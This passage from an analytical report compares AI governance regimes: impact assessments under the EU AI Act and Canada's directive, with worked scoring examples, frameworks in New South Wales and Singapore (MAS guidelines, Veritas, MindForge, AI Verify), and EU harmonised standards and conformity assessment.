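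The 2020 list covers a system's whole design, from data quality to energy use, whereas Article 27 requires a deployer to report on one use of a system and the people it could harm. The two overlap on human oversight and complaints. The list's opening pages are closer to Article 27. There, the expert group advised organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before starting the checklist, and gave sample questions about discrimination, children and privacy.

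The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act did not include a fundamental rights impact assessment, and the European Parliament added one in 2023. By then, EU data protection law had required a similar assessment for risky uses of personal data for five years. Article 27 refers to that assessment and not to the expert group's list, so the list's influence on the article is unproven. If the list's questions are reused, they would appear in the AI Office's template, but the article does not require the office to use them.

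Some public bodies will already have experience with impact assessments when they come to Article 27. The Dutch government piloted a Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, and its report on the pilot (Government of the Netherlands, 2024) recommended exploring how to align the assessment with the Act. The report also called for consistent use of terms such as "fundamental rights" and a clearer account of how the assessment relates to other risk and compliance checks. Municipalities that use the same algorithm needed a way to avoid duplicating each other's work. Article 27 helps a little here, since a deployer can rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases.

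### How Canada's assessment works

The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets administrative rules for Canada's federal civil service, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect on 1 April 2019. A department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses software to make an administrative decision about someone, such as whether to grant a benefit or permit. The rule also covers software that only supports an officer who makes the final decision, as the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains.

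According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the assessment is an online questionnaire that a department completes twice, at the start of design and again just before launch. The department publishes the second version in English and French. The Secretariat recommends a team with several kinds of expertise. The team must consult its lawyers and should have documentary evidence ready in case someone asks for it. The office of the government's chief information officer maintains the questionnaire, helps departments answer it and oversees their compliance.

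Each answer carries points. There are 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the steps a department takes to manage the risk.

| Group | Subject | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, groups served, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, who developed it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
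| Decision | Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and equality, and how reversible they are | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security, accuracy, bias | 16 | 55 |
| **Risk total** | | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | Whom the department consulted and when | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking | Data quality, procedural fairness, privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation total** | | **41** | **77** |

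The level follows from these points in four steps:

1. Add up the risk points to get the raw impact score.
2. Add up the mitigation points.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which means 62 points or more, take 15% off the raw impact score. If it is lower, leave the raw score alone.
4. Divide the result by 169. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high) and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

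Oddly, the weights let questions about data add more points than questions about the harm a decision might do. A system with the maximum 52 points for impact and none for anything else would score 31% and fall in Level II.

### A worked example

Suppose a department builds a model that scores applications for grants to adapt disabled people's homes and rejects the lowest scorers. The department's team gives the model 11 points for project, 8 for system, 9 for algorithm, 4 for decision, 32 for impact and 28 for data. The raw impact score is 92, or 54% of the maximum of 169, which is Level III.

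The team then earns 7 points for consultations and 55 for de-risking, for a total of 62. That is 80.5% of the 77 points available, so the deduction applies. Subtracting 15% (13.8 points) from the impact score of 92 leaves 78.2, or 46% of the maximum of 169, which lowers the system to Level II.

With 61 mitigation points, the team would have received no deduction and the system would have stayed at Level III. That one-point difference determines whether an official must make the final decision on each grant. The deduction is the same for a score of 62 or 77, so once a team meets the threshold, additional safeguards do not lower the level further.

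A department can also get a lower level by knowing less about its own software, which is hard to justify. The Secretariat tells teams that do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. For a mitigation question this is cautious, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. For a risk question, it can leave a real risk out of the score. If the grant team did not know the answers behind ten of its risk points, its raw score would fall to 82, or 49%, and the system would be at Level II without any deduction.

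Real results follow the same arithmetic, though these two come from an older version of the questionnaire with different maximum scores. Public Services and Procurement Canada published an assessment with a raw score of 54, a mitigation score of 37 and a current score of 46, which is 54 less 15%, rounded. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists a system for managing a backlog of claims with a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. That system got no deduction and was rated Level I.

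### What each level requires

At every level, departments must test for bias before launch, monitor results, consult their lawyers and tell people how to challenge a decision. Other duties depend on the level. The table lists the main ones from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
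|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One outside expert | One outside expert | Two outside experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A person | A person |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
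| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

A department can also meet the peer review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. At Levels III and IV, it must explain every refusal to the person concerned, while at Level I a general published explanation of common results is enough.

At Level IV, the directive requires two experts to review a system before launch. The department chooses them from categories in the directive, and nobody has to inspect the system independently afterwards. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for adapting American risk guidance to Canada, overstates this requirement by describing it as an independent audit.

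The directive doesn't provide for fines. If a department ignores it, the Treasury Board can take whatever measures it thinks appropriate under the Financial Administration Act, and individual officials can face consequences too. Some institutions are exempt, including the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner, who might otherwise be natural choices to check that others comply.

### How many assessments departments published

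Compliance was low at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported that only the Treasury Board had submitted an assessment, and that the defence department had not submitted one for one of its systems. By April 2024, five years after the directive took effect, the public collection had 18 entries. That month, the researcher Joanna Redden released a database of about 300 government AI tools, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 assessments that August. The total has grown since then. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* includes assessments that the immigration department released in November 2025.

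The published counts don't show how many systems the directive covered, so nobody can use them to calculate a compliance rate or to conclude that more than 270 assessments were missing in 2024. The directive covers software that makes or supports administrative decisions, and many government tools do neither. It also applied at first only to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. *SCITUS* gives 24 June 2026 as the date by which existing systems had to comply.

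The government's own reviews show that assessments were late or hard to find. People whom the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted for its third review of the directive wanted stronger oversight, a public register, and better assessments that were easier to find. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* recommended that departments publish assessments before a system goes live. At the time, departments had to complete the assessment before launch but could publish it later, so a person might receive an automated decision before there was any public record of the software. The April 2023 amendments required publication before launch and extended the directive to internal services, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

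In a further review in autumn 2024, five years into the compulsory scheme, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat was still proposing to collect basic information about compliance. In its *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, officials proposed that a senior official approve each assessment, that departments send in a summary of compliance before launch, and that the Secretariat publish an annual summary. Under the tool's current instructions, departments are to approve their updated assessments, so at least part of this took effect. The law professor Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that departments are supposed to put their assessments on the portal "(and some are)".

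On 28 November 2025 the government published a much longer list, its first AI Register (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register, from 42 institutions, and found that 86% were for internal use. They argue that the entries present AI as a set of reliable tools and leave out the discretion, training and uncertainty involved in running it, so the public can see the systems but has little basis for contesting them.

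The impact assessments contain some of the information that Das and colleagues find missing, such as the type of decision, the possible harm and the route of appeal. According to the OECD's description of the project, officials drew on these assessments when they compiled the register, along with access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. This was a modest reuse of records from one mandatory scheme to build part of another transparency measure. Officials needed the other sources because the assessments covered too few systems.

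### Departments and companies compared

Canadian companies faced no such duty over the same years. They had voluntary guidance, including a 2023 code for generative AI, and could have used the government's openly licensed questionnaire. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have required them to assess whether their systems were high-impact and to keep records. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, argue that a series of missed opportunities delayed the bill until it died. The June 2026 privacy bill does not cover AI in general but would place some duties on users of automated decision-making, according to Chambers' legal guide *Doing Business In* (2026).

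Required assessments clearly produced more public records than voluntary ones. Anyone can look up a federal department's published assessment, see its score and compare it with the duties for that level. A company that chose to assess its hiring software could keep the result private. Some companies surely did careful assessments, but a future regulator would have to ask each of them for the files, in whatever form they had kept them.

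The directive may not fully explain the difference between departments and companies. Departments already had open-government rules and a central office that could follow up with them, while companies have trade secrets and worry about lawsuits. A legal duty to assess would probably not have made companies publish their assessments unless it also required publication. The EU pilot is consistent with this, since it attracted hundreds of participants in half a year but produced feedback on a questionnaire and no public set of completed assessments.

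The slow start in Ottawa also shows that making a form compulsory does not ensure that people complete it. The records became more useful as officials added a publication deadline, senior approval and reporting, each of which came from a review of the directive in use. Advocates of soft law expect this kind of learning from a voluntary period, but here it took place under a binding rule.

### New South Wales

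New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, moved from principles to a required assessment after a short voluntary period, but only for its own agencies. It issued an AI ethics policy in 2020 and an assurance framework to implement it, which became compulsory in 2022. Gilbert + Tobin's *NSW Government Artificial Intelligence Assurance Framework* describes a self-assessment in which the officials responsible for a project answered questions about it. Projects that used widely available commercial AI without customising it were exempt.

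The state later closed that exemption. A 2024 circular, which appears in NSW Health's *National and state requirements*, made both the ethics policy and a renamed AI Assessment Framework mandatory for agencies. According to Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework*, agencies must now apply the framework to every use of AI, including uses outside a formal project.

New South Wales also specified who reviews projects. Under the rules in the NSW Government's *New AI Framework upholds safe use of transformative technology*, a committee of experts considered higher-risk projects that cost more than A$5 million. Cost is a poor guide to harm, since a cheap tool can affect many people. The redesigned framework of January 2026 seems to give risk more weight. In the example in the NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*, a public chatbot that helps people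 apply for services counts as high-risk because it may collect sensitive information and influence the advice they get. The agency must then complete privacy, legal, security and accessibility checks and send the project to the committee, whereas a Canadian department with a Level II or III system picks its own reviewer.

*NSW govt redesigns AI framework for agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that the redesign replaced "lengthy, subjective self-assessments" with a faster process. Digital NSW's own page, *Artificial intelligence*, still calls the framework a self-assessment, so agencies continue to supply the answers, and the committee gives an independent view only on the riskier projects.

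In August 2026 New South Wales replaced its ethics policy with an operational policy. Agencies must now follow Australia's national AI Ethics Principles and appoint an official accountable for compliance (Gliddon, 2026, *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*). The state thus made the voluntary principles of 2019 mandatory for its agencies through administrative policy, without a statute. A private company in Sydney that runs a chatbot like an agency's can still treat them as optional.

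## Singapore's path from ethics principles to testing tools to bank supervision

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which licenses the country's banks, insurers and fund managers, will soon hold them accountable for how they manage AI. It began with voluntary principles in November 2018 and issued supervisory guidelines in October 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government's technology and media agency, began working with companies in general at almost the same time. It has since produced governance frameworks and testing software but has not imposed any duties on them. Comparing the two agencies helps separate what the voluntary work achieved from what depended on the regulator's powers.

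### From FEAT to Veritas

MAS drew up its principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) with help from the industry. There are 14, as the law firm Linklaters notes: four on fairness, two on ethics, five on accountability and three on transparency. Each is about a sentence long. Under them, a firm should not systematically disadvantage a group of people through AI decisions unless it can justify doing so. It is as accountable for models it buys as for models it builds. Customers should be able to appeal a decision, and a firm should explain on request which data it used and how they affected the result.

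A bank could not check a credit model against these sentences without first deciding how to measure disadvantage and how much of it was justifiable. In November 2019 MAS announced Veritas, a consortium of financial and technology firms that would work this out. Its members started with fairness and in early 2021 published an assessment method, which they had tried on credit scoring and customer marketing. The method has five steps:

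1. State what the system is for and whom it could harm.
2. Examine the data and the model for unintended bias.
3. Measure how much worse the system treats some groups than others.
4. Justify any use of personal attributes, such as age or sex.
5. Check that someone monitors the system after launch.

The link from principles to testing tools is easy to trace because MAS set up Veritas to apply FEAT, and steps 3 and 4 of its method closely follow the first two principles. By mid-2023 the consortium had extended the method to ethics, accountability and transparency and released open-source software to help firms use it.

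It is less clear how far the method spread. In January 2026 ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for about 150 banks, asset managers and other firms in Asia, asked MAS to define "protected attributes" for Singapore, give guidance on proxy variables (such as a postcode that stands in for ethnicity) and provide more concrete direction on fairness testing. Veritas had published a method for such questions five years earlier. ASIFMA's letter mentioned Veritas only as a place where firms had explored how to divide responsibility with their suppliers.

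The letter suggests that the Veritas method had not settled the matter for the wider industry. It does not show that participants found the method useless, because many ASIFMA members never took part. Perhaps the method could not have settled the matter, because deciding which groups deserve protection is a policy question that a consortium of banks has no authority to answer.

### MindForge and the four matching parts

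Generative AI spread quickly after late 2022, and MAS responded with Project MindForge, another joint effort with industry. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes two phases. The first ended in November 2023 with a risk framework for generative AI. The second brought in insurers and capital markets firms and ended on 20 March 2026 with an AI Risk Management Toolkit. MAS developed the toolkit with 24 partners, according to MLex's *Singapore rolls out AI risk management toolkit for financial institutions* (2026).

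The toolkit covers older forms of AI, generative AI and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy. Its main component is a handbook with 17 recommendations, each broken down into specific practices, and a supplement of case studies. The toolkit builds explicitly on the FEAT principles, according to Hogan Lovells. The influence of Veritas is harder to document, except in the working arrangement, in which MAS convenes firms and they write up their practices.

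MAS had published draft guidelines on AI risk management on 13 November 2025. The draft and the handbook have the same four parts, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) also notes. MAS kept the four parts in the final guidelines and used them to set the starting dates.

| Draft guidelines, November 2025 | MindForge handbook, March 2026 | Final guidelines apply from |
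|---|---|---|
| AI oversight | Scope and oversight | 7 October 2027 |
| Risk management systems, policies and procedures | AI risk management | 7 October 2027 |
| Life cycle controls | AI lifecycle management | 7 October 2028 |
| Capability and capacity | Enablers | 7 October 2028 |

MAS released its draft guidelines four months before the consortium's handbook came out, which suggests that MAS did not take its structure from the handbook. Linklaters also reports that the consortium meant its Executive Handbook, a companion volume, to support the implementation of the proposed guidelines. However, MAS officials worked on both projects and could have carried ideas in either direction before anything was public. The matching parts are good evidence that MAS and the firms coordinated, but they do not show that the guidelines took anything from the handbook.

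A better-documented source for the draft guidelines is MAS's 2024 review of how a selection of banks managed AI. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), which reproduces the MAS announcement, describes the draft as building on that review. In December 2024, MAS published the good practices it had found. Some banks kept an inventory of their AI and rated each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the bank relied on it. In the draft guidelines, MAS proposed that all financial institutions keep an inventory and assess risk on the same three factors.

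Banks used these practices before they applied them to AI. In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance on model risk that called for banks to keep an inventory of their models and have independent staff validate them. Singapore's guidelines therefore draw many of their procedures from banking supervision, just as the EU's AI Act draws its risk management article from product safety law.

FEAT contributed more to the parts about customers. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a note on the consultation, MAS meant the guidelines to complement the 2018 principles. The draft covers fairness, explanations and channels for customers to seek redress, all of which FEAT covered and a traditional model-risk policy might well leave out. Because MAS is an enforcer, its use of these principles in the guidelines counts as carry-over, though it mostly adapted them instead of adopting them unchanged.

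### What legal force the guidelines have

MAS can issue binding notices to the firms it licenses. A firm that contravenes MAS guidelines, by contrast, commits no criminal offence and pays no civil penalty, according to Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach*, but how well it observes them may affect MAS's overall risk assessment of the firm.

That assessment matters because MAS can act on it in other ways. After repeated failures of digital services at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, MAS made the bank hold about S$1.6 billion in additional capital. In November 2023 it barred DBS from making non-essential IT changes for six months. These measures were unrelated to AI guidelines, but they show what a supervisor can do to a firm whose controls it distrusts, without a new law or a court case.

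Guidelines can also become binding later. In 2019 MAS issued a Notice on Cyber Hygiene that made basic security measures from its technology risk guidelines, such as prompt software patching, compulsory. It could do the same with part of the AI guidelines, such as the inventory.

Law firms already advise their clients to take the draft guidelines seriously. Hogan Lovells calls both the guidelines and the handbook non-binding, but expects MAS to be more likely to look at AI governance in routine inspections. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* describes the draft as less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act, yet refers to "detailed controls which FIs must adopt" and predicts major compliance work. The guidelines would not legally require those controls, but a bank's compliance department will probably treat them as mandatory.

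### What the industry asked for

MAS reported "strong support" in the consultation for a principles-based approach proportionate to risk (Tan, 2026, *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*). But two trade bodies that wrote on 30 January 2026 had substantial objections.

The Investment Company Institute (2026), which represents fund managers worldwide, opposed detailed guidelines for AI. It argued that rules on accurate information, cybersecurity and operational resilience already applied to fund managers whether or not they used AI, and that a separate regime could discourage them from trying useful tools. It encouraged MAS to focus on work such as MindForge instead. MAS had set up MindForge partly to help firms manage AI risk, and the institute was using it as a reason not to supervise that risk more closely. MAS went ahead with guidelines for all financial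 institutions.

ASIFMA broadly supported the guidelines but wanted many changes, including these:

- MAS should use the OECD's definition of an AI system.
- Firms should be free to use existing risk committees, including regional or global ones, and not have to create a committee for AI.
- Complexity should not be a main measure of risk, because a simple model can harm clients while a complicated internal tool may do no damage.
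- Only higher-risk uses should need a full entry in the inventory.
- The third-party provisions should cover AI that a firm buys, but not AI that its suppliers use while providing some other service.
- MAS should explain when it expects a "kill switch" that disables a system at once, and when a milder control such as limiting its use would be enough.

The clearest change was to the transition period, which MAS had proposed as a single 12 months. ASIFMA did not object to that, provided MAS supplied checklists and templates, but it also asked for longer or phased deadlines for the harder parts. The final guidelines give firms one year to meet expectations on oversight and risk management, and two years for life cycle controls and capability. The tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the same two stages. ASIFMA had suggested extra time for both life cycle management and the inventory. The inventory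 was in the draft's risk management part, so firms will probably need theirs by October 2027.

MAS conceded less on suppliers. Firms will be accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) also lists third-party risk among the key expectations. The 2018 principles had already made firms accountable for outside models, so MAS kept, and probably widened, a position that the industry had helped to write. Firms can still match their scrutiny of a supplier to the risk involved.

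ASIFMA also asked for guidance on systems of several AI agents working together. MAS was already working with the industry on safeguards for agents through a programme called BuildFin.ai, Lim (2026) reported in July in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*. MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on what further guidance firms need, according to Tan.

The voluntary work helped most visibly with the request for checklists and templates. MAS and its partners were able to publish the toolkit seven weeks after ASIFMA's letter only because they had been working on it for much longer. Without MindForge, MAS would have had to write a manual by itself or leave each firm to interpret the guidelines alone.

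### The frameworks for everyone else

IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission, the privacy regulator within IMDA, issued the first Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and a second edition a year later. The framework covers a company's internal governance, human involvement in decisions, day-to-day operations and communication with customers. Its most practical idea is a grid that helps a company choose how much human involvement a decision needs, based on how severe and how likely the harm would be. For instance, an online shop can let software recommend products without supervision, while a doctor should make the final decision on a diagnosis that software suggests.

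Alongside the second edition, IMDA and the World Economic Forum published a self-assessment guide similar to the EU's checklist of the same year. In 2024, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA had set up to develop testing tools, added a separate framework for generative AI. It covers nine subjects, including incident reporting and third-party testing.

IMDA went beyond checklists in May 2022 with AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit. In the process checks, a company answers questions about 11 principles and points to documents as evidence. On human oversight, for example, it would show who can intervene in the system and how. The company also runs technical tests on the model to measure its explainability, its robustness and how fairly it treats different groups. The company can run the software on its own computers, so it does not have to give its model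 or data to the government.

### A fairness test in numbers

Suppose a bank tests a lending model on 800 people from each of two groups, and already knows who would repay a loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 800 | 800 |
| Would repay | 500 | 225 |
| Would repay, but the model refuses them | 50 | 45 |
| **Wrongly refused, as a share of those who would repay** | **10%** | **20%** |
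| Would not repay, but the model approves them | 50 | 20 |
| Total approved | 500 | 200 |
| **Share of approved people who would repay** | **90%** | **90%** |

One of the fairness tests in AI Verify compares false negative rates, which here means the share of creditworthy applicants the model refuses. It refuses 50 of 500 such applicants in group A (10%) and 45 of 225 in group B (20%). Creditworthy applicants in group B are therefore twice as likely to be refused, so the model looks unfair on this test.

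The toolkit can also compare the share of approved applicants who would repay. That share is 90% in both groups (450 of 500 in group A and 180 of 200 in group B), so the model looks fair on this test. Both results are correct. The groups differ in how many people would repay, so a model with ordinary error rates can pass one test and fail the other.

AI Verify includes a decision tree to help a company choose a measure, but IMDA sets no pass mark. A bank using it has to decide whether wrongful refusals matter more than loan losses, and how large a gap it will accept. The bank also needs data with known outcomes, which is incomplete in lending because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. IMDA warns users that passing the tests does not guarantee that a system is free from bias or other risks.

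### Whether any binding rule uses AI Verify

No binding rule yet appears to require AI Verify or to give companies legal credit for using it, the kind of credit EU law gives for following harmonised standards. A Singaporean company can still show a good AI Verify report to its customers. IMDA has also matched the toolkit's checks to American risk guidance and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, so a company may be able to reuse its evidence elsewhere.

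IMDA's later work did not change this. The first version of AI Verify could not test chatbots and other generative systems, so in 2024 the agency released a separate tool, Project Moonshot, to test the language models behind them. In the 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications.

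This gave the participants the outside view that self-assessment lacks. The testers learned little from general benchmarks about whether an application was safe in its own setting, and they found that organisations seldom had suitable test data ready. In applications with several steps, the testers often had to check intermediate results as well as the final answer. Many used one language model to grade another's output, which worked only when people checked the grading carefully.

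The pilot was small and voluntary. Testers chose their methods to suit each application, so the pilot did not produce a single test that a regulator could require of everyone. Its results show roughly what a competent outside test involves, which would help an agency with the power to require one.

In January 2026, IMDA published another voluntary framework, this one for AI agents. It advises companies to limit in advance what an agent can access and do, keep named people accountable for it, use technical controls throughout its life, and teach users their own responsibilities. For example, a company might let an agent read a customer database but not edit it, and require a person to approve any payment. MAS announced its own work on agents six months later. That work will probably affect financial firms sooner than IMDA's framework, because MAS supervises them and can ask them about it.

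### Patient work or existing powers?

One view of this history is that waiting to write rules worked. While MAS was still learning about the technology, it began with 14 sentences of principles and let firms try out ways of applying them. By the time it issued guidelines, the industry had a detailed manual, written partly by the people who would have to follow it. Few governments that went straight to legislation could offer companies anything similar. The EU, by contrast, had to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems partly because technical standards were late.

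But IMDA was just as patient. It started two months after MAS, worked with many companies and produced more elaborate tests, yet no company outside finance has to use any of them. The most obvious explanation for the difference is that MAS licenses the firms it worked with. In 2024 MAS could examine what banks were doing, write expectations based on what it found and tell every other institution to meet them, while IMDA had to rely on companies that chose to take part.

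The comparison is not perfectly fair, because banks already had risk departments and model validators, whereas IMDA's frameworks also had to suit small companies with neither. The government also chose not to pass a general AI law, and that decision was not IMDA's to make. Enforcement powers alone would not have been enough. The Personal Data Protection Commission can fine companies, but its mandate covers personal data, not whether a model is robust or an agent makes a bad payment. MAS supervises the soundness of a whole firm, so a serious AI failure falls within its job whatever technology is involved.

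Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published a guideline on model risk in September 2025 that covers AI and takes effect in May 2027. Like Singapore's guidelines, it includes model inventories, risk ratings and controls across a model's life. The office had discussed AI with the industry, but it had nothing like Veritas's software or MindForge's handbook, and Canada's general AI bill had died eight months earlier. A supervisor with existing powers can evidently write similar guidelines without eight years of preparation.

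The powers therefore account for the guidelines' force and probably for most of their structure. The voluntary work made the guidelines easier to follow and helped add the provisions on fairness and appeals, which bank supervisors had not traditionally dealt with. Its value will become clearer after October 2027, when inspectors can begin asking firms for evidence. If inspectors accept the handbook's practices as a good way to meet the guidelines, the consortium's work will become part of supervision, but if each inspector asks for something different, firms may have prepared the wrong files.

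MAS is continuing its voluntary work now that it has guidelines. Its Future of Finance Institute started operations in November 2026, with the head of MAS's AI office as interim chief executive (Tan, 2026, *MAS’ Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus*). Financial firms will use it to share practical experience with AI and to develop good practices for AI agents, on which MAS plans to consult them in 2027.

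## Technical standards and outside auditors

A Singaporean bank can ask its supervisor what a guideline means. The EU's AI Act covers companies of every kind in 27 countries, and most of those companies have no such supervisor. EU legislators therefore left the details to technical standards and relied on auditors, some independent, to check products. Although the Ethics Guidelines and their checklist had been public for years by then, Europe's standards bodies missed both deadlines for turning the Act's requirements into standards an auditor could test against.

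### From a legal requirement to a test

The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985. Legislators set broad "essential requirements", and technical experts work out how to meet them. For the AI Act there are four steps:

1. The Commission requests standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies.
2. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards by consensus, and the national bodies comment and vote.
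3. The Commission checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.
4. From then on, the law presumes that a system built to the standard meets the corresponding requirements.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts a product has to show that it breaks the law. Under the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the presumption extends only as far as the standard does, so if a standard covers half of a requirement, the company must prove that it meets the other half.

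Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, which is too vague for an auditor to test a hiring tool against. A standard could specify the error rates to measure, the data to use and the records to keep, so that two auditors testing the same tool would get roughly the same result. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, how it judges standards. Tests must be reproducible, the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

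### Who does the checking

Before selling a high-risk system, its maker has to complete a conformity assessment. Who carries it out depends on the type of system.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and most other listed uses | The maker |
| Biometric systems, if the maker has fully applied harmonised standards | The maker or a notified body, as the maker prefers |
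| Biometric systems without such standards | A notified body |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, where the assessment needs a notified body | The market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
| AI in products with their own safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever that law specifies, often a notified body |

The Act lists eight categories of high-risk uses. According to *Article 43 conformity assessment*, makers in seven of them follow an "internal control" procedure, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* lists the steps. The maker confirms that its quality management system complies with the Act, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its design process and planned monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark.

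This procedure came from product law, but like the voluntary checklist of 2020, it has the maker assess its own work. The maker also takes on legal risk that the checklist did not create. It must keep the documents for ten years and hand them over on request, and an authority can fine it if the system does not meet the requirements.

For biometric systems, the lack of standards gives outside auditors more work when they are least equipped to do it. A maker with no harmonised standard to apply must go to a notified body, as the summary in the European Commission's *Article 43* indicates, and that body then has no agreed standard to test against.

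Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, read the Commission's draft as a plan for a Europe-wide system of AI auditing, described in other terms. They wanted changes or clarifications on seven points, above all verifiable criteria in place of vague concepts and stronger safeguards around internal checks. Legislators largely left the criteria to JTC 21 and kept internal control for the seven categories.

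### Two missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission formally requested standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The committee missed that deadline, then missed the August deadline set by an updated request in June 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service.

Two months before the first deadline, about a dozen Commission officials had reviewed every draft. They found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

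CEN and CENELEC published one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect as a harmonised standard to 14 October, 41 months after the Commission's request. The others were still in development that month.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything". With it, auditors can ask for a company's testing procedure, see who approved it and compare it with the records from the latest release. But the standard covers how a company runs its work, so auditors can't use it to judge whether a particular hiring tool is accurate enough. Standards for data quality, human oversight and accuracy, all subjects the expert group raised in 2019, were among those still missing.

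In the preamble to the European Union's amending regulation of July 2026, legislators gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU only gave itself more time. She has a point about standards, since a new date doesn't settle what the committee could not agree on. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" if standards are missing or inadequate, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so and was considering guidance instead.

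The delay matters most to small firms, which can't easily pay lawyers to work out what "appropriate" means. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) describes harmonised standards as central to efficient compliance with the Act. It draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing.

The committee's work was also harder to follow than the ethics work, because JTC 21 keeps its minutes and its members' affiliations confidential, whereas the Commission had published the names of its expert group. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the committee. The Commission replied that it held no official figures, but that civil society, public bodies, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts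 in a questionnaire run by a JTC 21 task group. Outsiders can't check either account without the affiliations.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, case record, 2026). Two days later, she called on the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

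### Why the ethics work left so few tests

An auditor who sees a "yes" to a question about bias on the expert group's checklist learns that somebody considered bias, but not how large the gap between groups was or how large a gap should have made the maker stop.

Agreeing on that size is harder than agreeing on the principle. Experts from many countries could endorse fairness in 2019 because doing so didn't commit them to a number. A standard has to specify a measure, and reasonable measures can conflict, as in the lending example from Singapore. More years of ethics work might have produced better measurements, but probably not thresholds. Even AI Verify left those to each company, and a voluntary body has little authority to decide how much unfairness or error the public should accept.

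The ethics period explains only part of the delay. The Act's final text appeared only in July 2024, nine months before the first deadline, so even a well-tested voluntary standard would have needed redrafting to fit it. Committees that work by consensus are also slow on any subject.

### What trial audits found

A few researchers tried auditing organisations and systems against ethical principles, which is known as ethics-based auditing. Mökander and colleagues reduce any such audit to three practical questions, all of which caused difficulty in the trials: what the auditor examines, against which measures, and who is responsible for each part of the process.

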